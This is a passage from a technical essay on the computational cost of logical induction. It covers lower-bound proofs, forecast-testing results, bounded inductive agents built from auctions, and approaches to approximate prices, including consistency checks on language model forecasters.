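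| Logical induction, using LIA | All efficient traders | No trader wins unlimited money at bounded risk | No constant factor; at least doubly exponential time for LIA as written | No, since computing the prices takes more than polynomial time |

Levin search can belong to its own class because the problem doesn't depend on the program solving it. A number's factors, for example, are the same whichever program looks for them. Putnam's sequence, by contrast, depends on the predictor's forecasts, and any class that contains the predictor also contains a program that generates this sequence. A similar difficulty arises for markets, because a trader with enough time to compute the prices in advance could bet on sentences about those prices.

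### Is the time limit the only difference?

Whether logical induction or Solomonoff induction is computable depends on the time limit we choose, so logical induction may seem to be just Solomonoff induction with a time limit. Speed priors are computable versions of Solomonoff's approach. Conversely, if traders could use any computable amount of time, no computable market could defeat them all, since some trader could compute the market's prices.

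We can give both methods the same limit to see what else affects the cost. List all polynomial-time predictors with clocks, let them join gradually as LIA's traders do, and average their forecasts, using 50% in place of each predictor's forecast until it joins. If predictor i joins on day s, this raises the bound on the mixture's extra loss by at most s − 1 bits, to −log₂ w(i) + s − 1. The mixture therefore competes with every polynomial-time predictor. If the predictors join slowly enough, the mixture's running time is only slightly more than polynomial, because the only work besides running them is ordinary arithmetic.

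LIA can run its traders with just as little computation, but it then has to go through possible worlds and search for prices. This extra computation comes from letting traders respond to the current prices and hold unsettled bets, not from the time limit. A sequence predictor receives each bit before it forecasts the next, so it can update its weights at once. A logical inductor may have to price a million sentences before the deductive process settles the first, and some are never settled. It limits the traders' losses by checking the truth values that unsettled sentences could still have.

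Garrabrant and colleagues point out that traders can also contribute knowledge that is less complete than a predictor's. The trader that buys pairs of A and not-A doesn't need to estimate the probability of A, but a predictor has to forecast every bit, including those it has no information about.

Suppose one predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 100% in odd positions and 50% in even positions, and a second predictor does the reverse. A mixture of only these two, starting with equal weights, gives the correct bit a probability of 75% in odd positions and 67% in even positions, and it never improves. Each predictor gains weight on the bits it predicts with certainty and loses it again on the next bit. The full mixture over all computable predictors does learn the sequence, but only because it includes a third predictor that gives the correct bit a probability of 100% in every position.

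Two traders could combine the same knowledge without a third. One would trade only on odd days and the other only on even days, and each would buy shares in the correct bit whenever they cost noticeably less than $1. Their orders would not interfere, and the share prices would have to approach $1 on both odd and even days.

A polynomial-time trader gets more steps each day, so it can eventually finish any particular computation that halts and then trade on the result. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices of a logical inductor dominate Solomonoff's universal mixture. If the axioms leave a sequence of bits completely open, then for every finite string x, the limiting price of "the sequence begins with x" is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the mixture gives x. This doesn't contradict Putnam's argument, because no program can compute the limiting prices.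 The computable prices on any given day don't have this guarantee.

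## Proving that no logical inductor is as fast as its traders

Every logical inductor takes more than polynomial time to compute its prices, even if it works nothing like LIA. This lower bound is far below LIA's running time, so logical inductors much faster than LIA may still exist.

### A sentence about its own price

Let χₙ be the sentence "this sentence's price on day n is below 50 cents". Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences turns this into a statement of arithmetic about the market's program. A trader can write χₙ down quickly because it contains the program's text rather than its output.

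Suppose some program could compute the price of χₙ on day n in time polynomial in n. A trader could run that program before writing its order. If the price is below 50 cents, χₙ is true and the trader buys one share. Otherwise χₙ is false and the trader sells one. Either way, the trader gains at least 50 cents. For example, at 40 cents it buys a share worth $1 and gains 60 cents, and at 70 cents it sells a worthless share and gains 70 cents.

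This trader's abrupt switch from buying to selling doesn't break the continuity rule, because the rule applies only to the formula, and this trader's formula contains no prices. The program first compares the price with 50 cents and then writes either "buy 1" or "sell 1". Either order is continuous because it doesn't change with the prices.

LIA defeats this trader because LIA is too slow for the trader to simulate. LIA's prices depend on the orders of every trader that has joined, so the trader would have to simulate LIA running the trader itself. It can't finish the simulation within its own time limit, so it never places an order.

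### One open bet at a time

The trader's gain is certain only once the deductive process settles χₙ. Until then, χₙ has the wrong truth value in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost up to 50 cents. Suppose the deductive process settles χₙ on day 2ⁿ and the trader bets every day. By day 1,000 it has nine settled bets and 991 open ones, so its net loss could be almost $500 in some plausible world. The possible loss keeps growing, so the trader doesn't exploit the market even though it wins every bet.

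The trader avoids this by waiting for each bet to settle before placing the next. The deductive process may be slow, so checking whether a bet has settled may take too long. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a "maybe open" test. On day n, the trader goes through each day m from 1 to n. It spends at most n steps per day computing the list of proved sentences for day m and checking whether that list settles the bet. If no check succeeds in time, the trader treats the bet as still open. It may recognize a settled bet late, but it never treats an open bet as settled. The test takes about n² steps.

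The trader's program receives only the number n, so it also has to work out when it placed its earlier bets. It repeats the test for every day from 1 to n, which takes about n³ steps. It doesn't need the old prices, because the timing of the bets doesn't depend on whether the trader bought or sold. Computing the price on day n takes polynomial time by assumption, so the trader is efficient.

The trader's net worth never falls below −50 cents, and every settled bet adds at least 50 cents in all plausible worlds. The trader therefore exploits the market, although doing so may take a very long time. If the test takes until day 2ⁿ to recognize that the bet from day n has settled, the trader bets on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not until day 2^65,536. The logical induction criterion has no deadline, so even a trader this slow shows that the market isn't a logical inductor.

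For every k, a logical inductor takes more than nᵏ steps to price χₙ on all but finitely many days. Otherwise, a trader could run the market's program for nᵏ steps each day and bet only if it finished. The program would finish within that limit on infinitely many days, and the trader would exploit the market.

A shorter proof also shows that the market can't always be fast. It uses the rule that when a program can quickly list provable sentences, one for each day, their prices must approach $1, and likewise $0 for refutable sentences. If a program could quickly compute the price of χₙ, it could sort the χₙ into provable sentences, priced below 50 cents, and refutable ones, priced at 50 cents or more. At least one of these groups is infinite, and its prices can't approach the required value.

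### What the proof assumes

The theory behind the deductive process must be able to represent computer programs, which Garrabrant and colleagues' shorter paper explains as proving that each computation has its correct value and no other. Peano arithmetic meets this condition. Since the market's program always produces a price, the theory then proves or refutes every χₙ. The deductive process must also eventually rule out exactly the worlds that contradict the theory, so that every bet settles correctly. The standard list of theorems with proofs of at most n characters does this.

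The theory must also be consistent. If the deductive process output a contradiction, no world would be plausible from that day on, so no trader's later net worth would count towards exploitation. A market that priced every sentence at 50 cents forever would then meet the criterion with almost no computation.

The bound applies even if the deductive process publishes nothing, as long as the market prices sentences of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a growing list of axioms gives another logical inductor. The conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at $1. If we condition on the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic on day n, we get a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. Computing each conditional price takes only two of the original prices and a division. If the original market could price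 every sentence of polynomial length in polynomial time, the conditional market could too, which is impossible.

### How a logical inductor prices such sentences

In a logical inductor, the price of χₙ on day n converges to 50 cents. One of the traders that forces this buys a full share when the price is at least 1/n dollars below 50 cents, nothing when it is 50 cents or more, and a proportional amount in between. On day 100, it buys a full share at 49 cents and half a share at 49.5 cents. Every sentence it buys is true, so the price can't keep falling noticeably below 50 cents. A trader that sells above 50 cents similarly keeps the price from staying too high.

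The same theorem covers other thresholds. The price of the sentence "my price on day n is below 80 cents" converges to 80 cents. It can't always be slightly below 80 cents, because then every sentence would be true and a trader could gain about 20 cents a share by buying. It can't always be 80 cents or more either, because then every sentence would be false. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences so far comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. At those times, the price has been slightly below the threshold on about four days out of five.

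Traders can't predict which days these will be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices are unbiased on any infinite set of days that an efficient trader can pick out, if the days are far enough apart for the trader to learn each result before the next day in the set. On days spaced this way, a polynomial-time program that guesses whether the price of χₙ will be below 50 cents does no better in the long run than a coin toss. If it were right more than half the time, the price would be biased on the days when it guessed "below" or on the days when it guessed "not below".

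The price is easy to estimate, because it is almost exactly 50 cents, but it is hard to find which side of 50 cents it is on. A market can't avoid this difficulty by rounding the price to 50 cents, because the rounded prices would form a new market in which "my price is below 50 cents" would be false every day. A trader could sell a share at 50 cents each time its previous bet settled and would never lose.

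### Renumbering the days

The day is only a label, so a market might seem faster if we numbered its days differently. Suppose we keep any logical inductor's prices, and the deductive process's lists, only for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, so that new day n is old day 2^(2ⁿ). The new market resists even traders that take exponential time, up to 2^(nᶜ) steps on new day n for any constant c.

If one of these exponential-time traders could exploit the new market, another trader could exploit the original market by copying its trades on the days we kept and doing nothing on the others. If the exponential-time trader takes 2^(n³) steps on new day n, it needs 2^1,000 steps on new day 10. That is old day 2^1,024, so the copying trader needs fewer steps than the number of the day. The copying trader therefore runs in polynomial time by the old numbering, but no polynomial-time trader can exploit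 the original logical inductor.

The renumbered market defeats stronger traders, but it isn't faster relative to them. Computing its price for new day n takes longer than any polynomial in 2^(2ⁿ), while each of those traders takes at most 2^(nᶜ) steps.

We could also try giving the market more time by updating its prices less often. Suppose a version of LIA needs at most 2^(2^m) steps to compute its prices for day m. A new market could post those prices on day 2^(2^m) and repeat them until day 2^(2^(m+1)), when the next prices are ready. This market would never need more than about n steps on day n.

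But the repeated prices soon go out of date. From day 65,536 until day 4,294,967,295, the new market would post LIA's prices for day 4. LIA computed them in at most 65,536 steps, so at most 65,536 sentences can have prices above zero. A trader could buy a share in a different simple truth each day, such as "1+1=2", "2+1=3" and "3+1=4". It would get more than four billion of these at a price of zero. The same would happen with every later list, so the trader would exploit the market.

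Repeating prices also multiplies small errors. If LIA's day-4 prices for A and not-A sum to 93.75 cents, a trader that buys a pair on each of the repeated days gains about $268 million. In the original market, it could trade at those prices on only one day and would gain 6.25 cents.

The lower bound doesn't depend on how quickly the deductive process works, because every bet on χₙ would still settle eventually if the process were slower.

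### Markets that don't run their traders

A logical inductor doesn't have to run traders as LIA does, because the criterion restricts the prices, not how the market computes them. One theorem may seem to suggest otherwise, since it shows that for every logical inductor, there is a market with the same prices in which all the efficient traders take part.

The proof starts with the inductor's prices and adds one extra trader. Each budgeted copy of an efficient trader can win only a limited amount at these prices, so we can choose weights that keep the total winnings below $1. If the first three copies can win at most $10, $1,000 and $1 million, weights of 1/20, 1/4,000 and 1/8,000,000 reduce these limits to 50, 25 and 12.5 cents. Halving the limit for each further copy keeps the total within $1. The extra trader takes the other side of the weighted copies' combined order each day, so it never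 loses more than $1. It also offers to buy any traded sentence below the inductor's price and to sell it above that price. All the orders then cancel out at exactly the inductor's prices.

The extra trader needs the inductor's prices before it can place these orders. So although the theorem shows that we can describe any logical inductor as a market full of traders, the program that computes the prices may use a completely different method and never run any of those traders.

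Such a program still can't run in polynomial time. The trader that bets on χₙ uses only the program's output, so the lower bound applies whatever method the program uses.

### More than polynomial time

The argument with χₙ rules out polynomial time, but it doesn't show that a logical inductor needs exponential time. It leaves open a running time of n^(log₂ n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. On day 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, while 2ⁿ is about 10^308.

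A stronger bound holds if the market writes its prices as ordinary fractions, because traders can react to tiny differences in price. A trader can compute 2^(2ⁿ) by squaring 2 n times, which lets it place an order that rises from zero to a full share as the price of χₙ falls from 50 cents to 2^(−2ⁿ) dollars below 50 cents. As before, every sentence it buys is true, so from some day on, the price of χₙ can never be that far below 50 cents.

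But the price must be below 50 cents on infinitely many days, since otherwise a trader could profit by always selling. On all but finitely many of those days, it is less than 2^(−2ⁿ) dollars below 50 cents. A fraction a/b that isn't exactly ½ differs from ½ by at least 1/(2b), so the price's denominator must exceed 2^(2ⁿ − 1). Just writing this denominator takes at least 2ⁿ binary digits, which rules out a running time of n^(log₂ n).

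This bound depends on how traders write their orders and how the market writes its prices. If traders had to write their formulas out in full, the same argument would show only that prices need more than polynomially many digits. A market might also save time by giving its prices in a shorter notation, such as "½ − 1/2^(2^40)".

For traders that write their formulas out in full, an exponential lower bound would be very difficult to prove, because LIA's searches take a long time but little memory. A redesigned LIA could try one world and one list of prices at a time, reusing the same memory for each. If the deductive process publishes one short theorem a day and the traders join slowly enough, the memory needed grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

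PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If every problem in PSPACE had a polynomial-time solution, this redesigned LIA could run in slightly more than polynomial time. Proving that every such market needs exponential time would therefore prove P ≠ PSPACE, which no one has yet done.

### Tests that judge forecasts afterwards

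PSPACE also appears in a lower bound for weather forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of rain each day, and after n days a test compares the forecasts with the weather and either passes or fails the forecaster. A fair test almost always passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass any fair test with high probability, whatever the weather, by suitably randomizing the forecasts.

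Sandroni's result puts no limit on the forecaster's computing time. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) gives a fair test that runs in linear time. To pass it without knowing how nature chooses the weather, a forecaster must be able to solve PSPACE-hard problems.

Fortnow and Vohra also describe a simpler test based on factoring. It treats the wet and dry days as binary digits that spell out a number followed by a list of factors. A forecaster fails only if the list is the correct prime factorization and the forecaster, after seeing the number, gave that list a probability below a small threshold, such as 1%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because a list with a true probability below 1% rarely appears. But to pass reliably, a forecaster who knows nothing has to give the correct factors a probability of at least 1% for every number. Anyone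 could then factor a number in about a hundred tries by drawing lists at random from the forecasts.

The PSPACE test replaces the factors with a conversation. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power answers random questions from a verifier with limited time. Adi Shamir showed that a prover can convince the verifier this way of any correct "yes" answer to a PSPACE problem, while a false claim almost always fails. The test treats the weather as a record of one of these conversations. It fails the forecaster if the verifier would accept the record and the forecasts made none of the verifier's random questions too likely and gave the prover's answers a combined probability of at most 1/n. A forecaster that passes whatever the weather must therefore predict the answers well enough to replace the prover.

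This doesn't show that logical inductors must solve PSPACE-hard problems, because these tests can catch errors that traders can't exploit. A test can easily check the factors after they appear, but a trader has to bet beforehand, so it must be able to predict the correct factors to profit from a low price on them. Suppose the deductive process reveals a 1,000-digit binary factor one digit at a time, and no efficient trader can predict the digits. A market can safely price each digit at 50 cents, although this gives the whole factor a probability of only 2^(−1,000). A forecaster that did the same would fail the factoring test. A logical inductor can also make any finite number of bad forecasts, while a forecaster can fail a test after a single sequence.

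Another of Fortnow and Vohra's results is closer to the lower bound for markets. For any time limit, they construct a fair test that every forecaster within the limit eventually fails and that needs only polynomially more time than the forecasters. Like Putnam's argument, the proof takes the forecasters in turn and builds a sequence from bits to which they give a probability of at most 1/2. The test fails any forecaster that gives this sequence too low a probability. With a single forecaster and a threshold of 1%, seven bits are enough, because the forecaster gives them a combined probability of at most 1/128.

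Fortnow and Vohra note that their proofs require that nature can follow complicated probability distributions. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, show that if a polynomial-time algorithm determines the weather, a polynomial-time forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any fair polynomial-time test with high probability.

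## Changing the requirement to lower the cost

No program can meet the logical induction criterion in polynomial time, but a usable reasoner may not have to meet it. It could make decisions instead of pricing every sentence, resist a smaller class of traders, or compute only approximate prices. The first change saves the most computation, because it removes both the search through worlds and the search for a fixed point.

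### Choosing instead of pricing

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that, in each round, picks one option from a finite list, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between $0 and $1. The agent learns from hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward in every round. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions.

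First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If it estimates e(t) and receives r(t) in round t, the average of e(t) − r(t) over all rounds so far must eventually stay below any given positive number. This condition alone is easy to meet, since an agent that always estimates zero never overestimates.

The second condition, coverage, applies to any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must test such a hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the hypothesis's record, the sum of reward minus promise over those rounds, must fall without limit.

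Suppose that in round t the agent can take a sure payment, which varies from round to round, or a bet that pays $1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of π is a 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises that amount. It keeps every promise, so its record can't fall, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 50 cents on average in the test rounds, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 49 cents too. Other hypotheses promise 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on.

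Because the agent can't overestimate, it must earn these amounts on average. It can do so only by taking the bet when the sure payment is below 50 cents and the sure payment when it is above 50 cents, with ever rarer exceptions. The agent therefore comes to act as if each digit had a 50% chance of being a 1, although neither condition is stated in terms of probability.

### An auction between hypotheses

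Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction every round. Each hypothesis starts with an empty account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) dollars for hypothesis i in round n.

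Suppose one option always pays 10 cents and another always pays 50 cents. Hypothesis 1 falsely promises 90 cents for the first option, and Hypothesis 2 correctly promises 50 cents for the second. In round n, Hypothesis 1 gets an allowance of 1/n dollars and Hypothesis 2 gets 1/(4n) dollars. Hypothesis 1 wins the tie in round 1. All amounts in the table are in cents.

| Round | Boastful bid | Honest bid | Reward | Boastful balance afterwards | Honest balance afterwards |
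|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 110 | 25 |
| 2 | 90 | 25 | 10 | 80 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 37.5 | 10 | 43.3 | 45.8 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 50 | 68.3 | 56.3 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 61.3 |
| 6 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 46.7 | 65.4 |

From then on, the boastful hypothesis has to save its allowance until it has more than 50 cents, and it loses most of that money each time it wins. It wins only 16 of the first 1,000 rounds, including rounds 8, 12, 18 and 27. The agent earns an average of 49.4 cents per round over those 1,000 rounds.

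Bookkeeping shows that the agent doesn't overestimate. Money enters the accounts as rewards and allowances and leaves as winning bids, which are the agent's estimates. No balance can fall below zero, so the estimates can't total more than the rewards plus the allowances. In the example, the allowances for the first 1,000 rounds come to $9.36, less than a cent a round, and would come to only about $12 with infinitely many hypotheses. The average allowance per round keeps falling because the allowances shrink.

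The allowances also ensure that the agent keeps testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate. Each hypothesis's allowances shrink, but they add up to an unlimited amount, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, its balance must be smaller than its promise, or it would have won. So a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the estimate keeps returning to a balance below $1, despite all its allowances. It can lose money only in rounds it wins, and the agent tests it in those rounds.

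### A BRIA is almost as fast as its hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA covering all hypotheses that run in time O(g(t)) can itself run in time O(g(t)q(t)), where q is any easily computed function that grows without limit, however slowly. A hypothesis runs in time O(g(t)) if it takes at most some constant times g(t) steps in round t, and the constant can differ between hypotheses.

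The hypotheses join gradually, as traders do in LIA. A hypothesis has no money before its first allowance, so the agent can ignore it until then. Suppose g(t) is t², and five hypotheses with constants of at most 20 have joined by round 1,000. Running them in that round takes at most 5 × 20 × 1,000,000 steps, or 100 million. The factor q(t) is the number of hypotheses times the largest constant, here 100, and the builder can keep it small by delaying new hypotheses. Besides running the hypotheses, the agent only has to find the highest bid and update the accounts.

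The factor could be log log t, for example, which is still below 9 in round 10^150 with base-2 logarithms. It can't stay below a fixed limit, because no BRIA that covers all these hypotheses runs in time O(g(t)). If one did, a hypothesis could run the agent's program, find which option the agent would choose, and promise $1 for a different one. It would outpromise the agent whenever the agent estimated less than $1, and the agent would never test it. The proof assumes only that the agent has at least two options and estimates less than $1 in infinitely many rounds.

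The same kind of diagonal argument gives the lower bound for logical inductors, but the known algorithm for BRIAs nearly reaches their lower bound. With hypotheses of every polynomial running time, the auction would take slightly more than polynomial time, while LIA as written takes at least doubly exponential time.

These theorems cover the number of steps per round but not how many rounds the agent needs. With allowances of 1/(n × i²), hypothesis 10 would need more than 10^21 rounds to save the 50 cents it needs to outbid the honest hypothesis. Allowances of 1/(√n × i²) also meet the conditions of the proof and would reduce this to fewer than 1,000 rounds. But the agent might then overestimate by up to 3.3 cents a round on average over the first 10,000 rounds, instead of 0.16 cents.

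### Why the auction avoids LIA's searches

LIA has to find a fixed point because its traders' orders depend on the prices those orders help to set. In the auction, each hypothesis makes its promise without seeing the other bids, so the agent only has to pick the highest bid. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) points out that an auction can easily allocate a single good, while equilibrium prices for many goods are often intractable to compute. A BRIA sells one good in each round, the right to choose an option and collect its reward.

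Sudhir and Tran-Thanh place BRIAs in a line of learning systems that began with John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985, in which simple rules bid to act. In Eric Baum's Hayek machine of 1999, the winning program pays its bid to the previous winner, so a program can profit by leaving a good situation for the next winner. A BRIA's winning bid goes to nobody, because the agent aims only for the best reward in the current round.

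The auction doesn't have to list worlds either. LIA lists them because a trader may hold thousands of unsettled shares, whose value depends on which sentences turn out to be true. In the auction, the reward arrives before the next round, so each hypothesis has a definite cash balance and no open bets.

A BRIA has no difficulty with choices whose rewards depend on its own program. Suppose the first option always pays 50 cents, and the second pays $1 if the agent's program picks the first option and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would always want the one it wasn't going to choose. A BRIA uses only the rewards it receives. It gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the 50 cents in almost every round.

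Researchers often judge learning agents by their regret, the difference between what they earned and what the best hypothesis would have earned. In this example, an agent that takes the 50 cents misses $1, and one that takes the other option misses 50 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues note that only an agent with access to independent random numbers could keep its average regret near zero. Their criterion avoids this requirement because it doesn't depend on what an untaken option would have paid.

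### What an agent without prices gives up

A BRIA doesn't assign probabilities to all sentences. We could learn something about its view of a sentence by letting it choose between a bet on the sentence and a sure payment, but this works only for sentences that somebody offers as bets and then settles. If the bet is on Goldbach's conjecture and nobody proves or refutes it, the agent gets no reward to learn from.

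Settling the bets can also take far more computation than running the agent. In the example with π, if the agent takes the bet in round t, somebody has to compute the 2^t-th digit before the round can end. Known methods take roughly 2^t steps, which is about 10^30 in round 100. The theorems about how much computation is needed count only the agent's. A logical inductor can keep pricing new digits while the old ones remain unsettled.

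A BRIA also doesn't have to treat related sentences consistently. In a logical inductor, the sum of the prices of A and not-A must approach $1, even if nobody ever proves or disproves A. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified BRIA criterion could ensure this. They do prove a weaker guarantee, that if a quickly identifiable option always pays at least some quickly computable amount, a BRIA's average reward eventually reaches at least the average of those amounts. For example, an agent that can always get 50 cents by refusing a deal will not keep accepting less.

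Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could construct a BRIA from a logical inductor that makes some of its choices pseudo-randomly. If they are right, a logical inductor's prices contain enough information to make a BRIA's decisions, but making them this way would take a great deal of computation.

### Defeating fewer traders

Someone who needs prices for many sentences could keep LIA and give it weaker traders to defeat. Weaker traders take less time to run, but running traders is not the largest part of the computation. The time saved depends on how many sentences each trader can mention.

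| Trader's time limit on day n | Sentences it may have traded by day n | Worlds Budgeter may have to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| n^k steps | Up to about n^(k+1) | 2^(n^(k+1)) |
| n steps | Up to about n² | 2^(n²) |
| A fixed number of steps | A fixed number, m | 2^m |

Limiting the traders to linear time makes the exponents smaller, but the searches remain exponential. A trader that takes n² steps a day could mention up to 338,350 sentences by day 100, which gives about 10^101,853 combinations of truth values. A trader that takes n steps a day could mention up to 5,050 sentences, which still gives about 10^1,520 combinations. Linear-time traders can also write enormous orders by repeated squaring.

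A market that resists only linear-time traders would keep some of a logical inductor's properties. To prove that prices come to obey the laws of probability, Garrabrant and colleagues use traders that place the same simple order every day, which takes about log n steps to write. Their proof that each price converges uses a slower trader. It has to track its holdings, so on day n it writes out 3n + 2 equations that cover every earlier day. Because these equations include day numbers, writing them takes slightly more than linear time, so the proof would need a faster trader to work for this market.

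Some proofs are easy to adapt. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of a sentence can't approach zero unless the sentence is refutable, using a trader that takes about n³ log n steps. A linear-time trader could replace this one by trading only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because it would then have only about log n earlier trading days to describe.

Restricting traders to constant time greatly reduces the computation needed to list worlds, but these traders can enforce far less. A program that always stops within 1,000 steps can write only finitely many different orders, so it can trade only a fixed set of sentences. It can't buy "on input n the program returns 0, 1 or 2" for a new n every day. A market that resists only such traders might price each of these sentences at zero when it first appears and correct the price much later. It would lose the ability to use a pattern to price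 sentences before they are proved, which was the main reason for wanting a logical inductor.

Two hard problems remain even with constant-time traders. First, Budgeter has to check whether each of the 2^m combinations agrees with what the deductive process has published, which is a satisfiability problem whose size depends on the published list. Second, finding the prices is PPAD-hard even when the combined order is a linear function of the prices, and we can build any linear order from tiny traders that each buy one sentence according to the price of another.

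The traders could also be neural networks of a fixed size. Many networks use only addition, multiplication and max(0, x), which the language for trading strategies allows, so a trader could write out such a network as its formula, with prices as inputs and orders as outputs. If each network has a billion 16-bit weights, the class is finite but contains about 10^(4.8 billion) networks. A builder would have to choose a few, and the guarantee would cover only those.

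With a fixed set of networks trading a fixed set of sentences, the price search can become polynomial in n. Suppose there are five sentences, the orders change gradually with the prices, and MarketMaker may lose 1/n² dollars on day n. A grid with a spacing of about 1/n² then has about n^10 price lists. On day 100 that is still about 10^20 lists, so the builder would need a better method than trying them all.

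### Letting traders cash in matching shares

A different change could make it easier to check whether a trader can pay its debts. In the essay *Market Logic I*, Abram Demski describes an earlier draft of logical induction that enforced logic through exchange rules. Anyone who owned a share of A and a share of not-A could exchange the pair for $1. If the prices were 50 and 45 cents, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange them for $1. Similar rules can cover "and" and "or".

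Demski uses the example to discuss which logic a market should follow, but it also shows why one way of reducing LIA's computation fails. The Budgeter could avoid listing worlds by assuming the worst about every share separately, but this shortcut would wrongly remove the trader that buys pairs at 90 cents. If that trader could cash in each pair immediately, it would hold only money, and the shortcut would give the right answer.

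In the market Demski sketches, a trader that sells a share it doesn't own must keep $1 in cash to cover it, so checking its solvency takes only addition.

Exchange rules may leave more work for the traders. A trader might hold a complicated set of shares that is certain to pay at least $1, but it would have to find the exchanges that turn them into cash, which could amount to finding a long proof. If the trader couldn't find one in time, the shortcut might remove it even though it could never lose. Demski's market would also still have to search for prices, since it relies on a fixed-point theorem to set them.

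### Finding approximate prices

Garrabrant and colleagues left a practical experiment to others, but suggested that it find approximately stable prices by a standard method such as gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly makes a small change in the direction that reduces an error measure fastest. MarketMaker already computes a suitable measure, the most that the combined trader could gain in any world, which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else.

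This can work where simple price adjustment fails. In the matching-pennies example, the adjustment rule makes the prices spiral away from the fixed point. If p and q are the prices of A and B, however, the most the trader can gain is

(|p − ½| + |q − ½|) / 2.

At prices of 60 and 40 cents, this is 10 cents, and it falls as either price moves towards 50 cents. So gradient descent with small enough steps ends up close to the fixed point.

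With other orders, gradient descent can get stuck. Suppose a trader buys 0.4 shares at 10 cents, 0.1 shares at 30 cents, 0.4 shares at 50 cents and none at 80 cents, with the order changing steadily between these prices. At 30 cents the trader can gain 7 cents, and a small price change in either direction would increase that gain. Gradient descent starting from 10 cents would therefore stop at 30 cents and never reach the fixed point at 80 cents. MarketMaker could detect the failure by computing the remaining gain, and could then start again from another price.

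Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention that even simple price adjustment is known to work when the goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good never reduces the demand for another. Logical traders often break this condition. For example, the trader that buys A and not-A in pairs demands less of A when the price of not-A rises, just as a higher price for left shoes reduces the demand for right shoes.

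How much a trader can gain from approximate prices depends on its weight. Suppose MarketMaker lets the combined trader gain up to a tenth of a cent every day, and this limit doesn't shrink over time. A budgeted trader with a weight of 1/1,000 could then gain as much as $1 a day forever. The market would no longer meet the logical induction criterion, though it would still limit how fast each trader could profit.

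Published code and experiments since 2016 have covered only parts of this plan. The Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, a package that accompanies a guide for software engineers, implements LIA directly and is written for "simplicity over efficiency". It searches for prices by brute force. The user supplies one trading program with each update, because listing all possible programs would make the code impossible to test.

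The package's sample run has two updates. After the first, "the sky is blue" is priced at $1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" at $0. After the second, the prices are swapped. The first pair of prices is inconsistent, which the criterion allows early on. The run shows that the code works on toy sentences, but two updates are far too few to show whether such a market learns anything useful.

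Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested the betting idea on a larger scale, without a market, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked language models for the probabilities of related events and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from the answers. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the bettor is sure to win about 1 cent against a standard automated market maker. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, was at least this inconsistent on 58% of such pairs taken from forecasting websites and 52% of those based on news articles.

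Paleka and colleagues also built a program that corrects a model's forecasts. For example, it takes the model's forecasts for an event and its opposite, and replaces them with the consistent probabilities that the bettor would use against those forecasts. They applied this correction to GPT-4o mini in up to four layers. Each layer needs two forecasts from the layer below, so four layers need 16 forecasts from the model for one answer.

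The corrected forecasts became more consistent on the relationships that the program checked, but not reliably on others, and they did not reliably become more accurate. A single trader in a logical inductor has the same limitation, since it corrects only the errors it bets on. LIA gets its broad guarantee by including every efficient trader, and a version that uses less computation leaves some of them out.

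### Why not search for a program that predicts well?

One could object that traders are unnecessary, because a developer could use ordinary machine learning, or a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction, to search for a fast and fairly simple program that gives accurate probabilities for mathematical statements. If a trader could exploit that program, the program's errors would follow a pattern, and a powerful enough search would find another program that corrects the pattern and predicts better.

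The objection is largely right about questions that are answered quickly, where a weighted average of fast predictors is enough. Someone who only wants to predict the next bit of a sequence doesn't need LIA's extra machinery.

A search that scores programs by their accuracy on settled sentences is weaker for questions that stay open. Suppose two programs have given identical forecasts for every sentence settled so far, but one gives an unproved sentence A and its negation 50% each, and the other gives them 60% each. The search gives both programs the same score, and will always do so if A is never settled. A trader can immediately start selling both sentences at the second program's prices, because exactly one of them is true in every plausible world.

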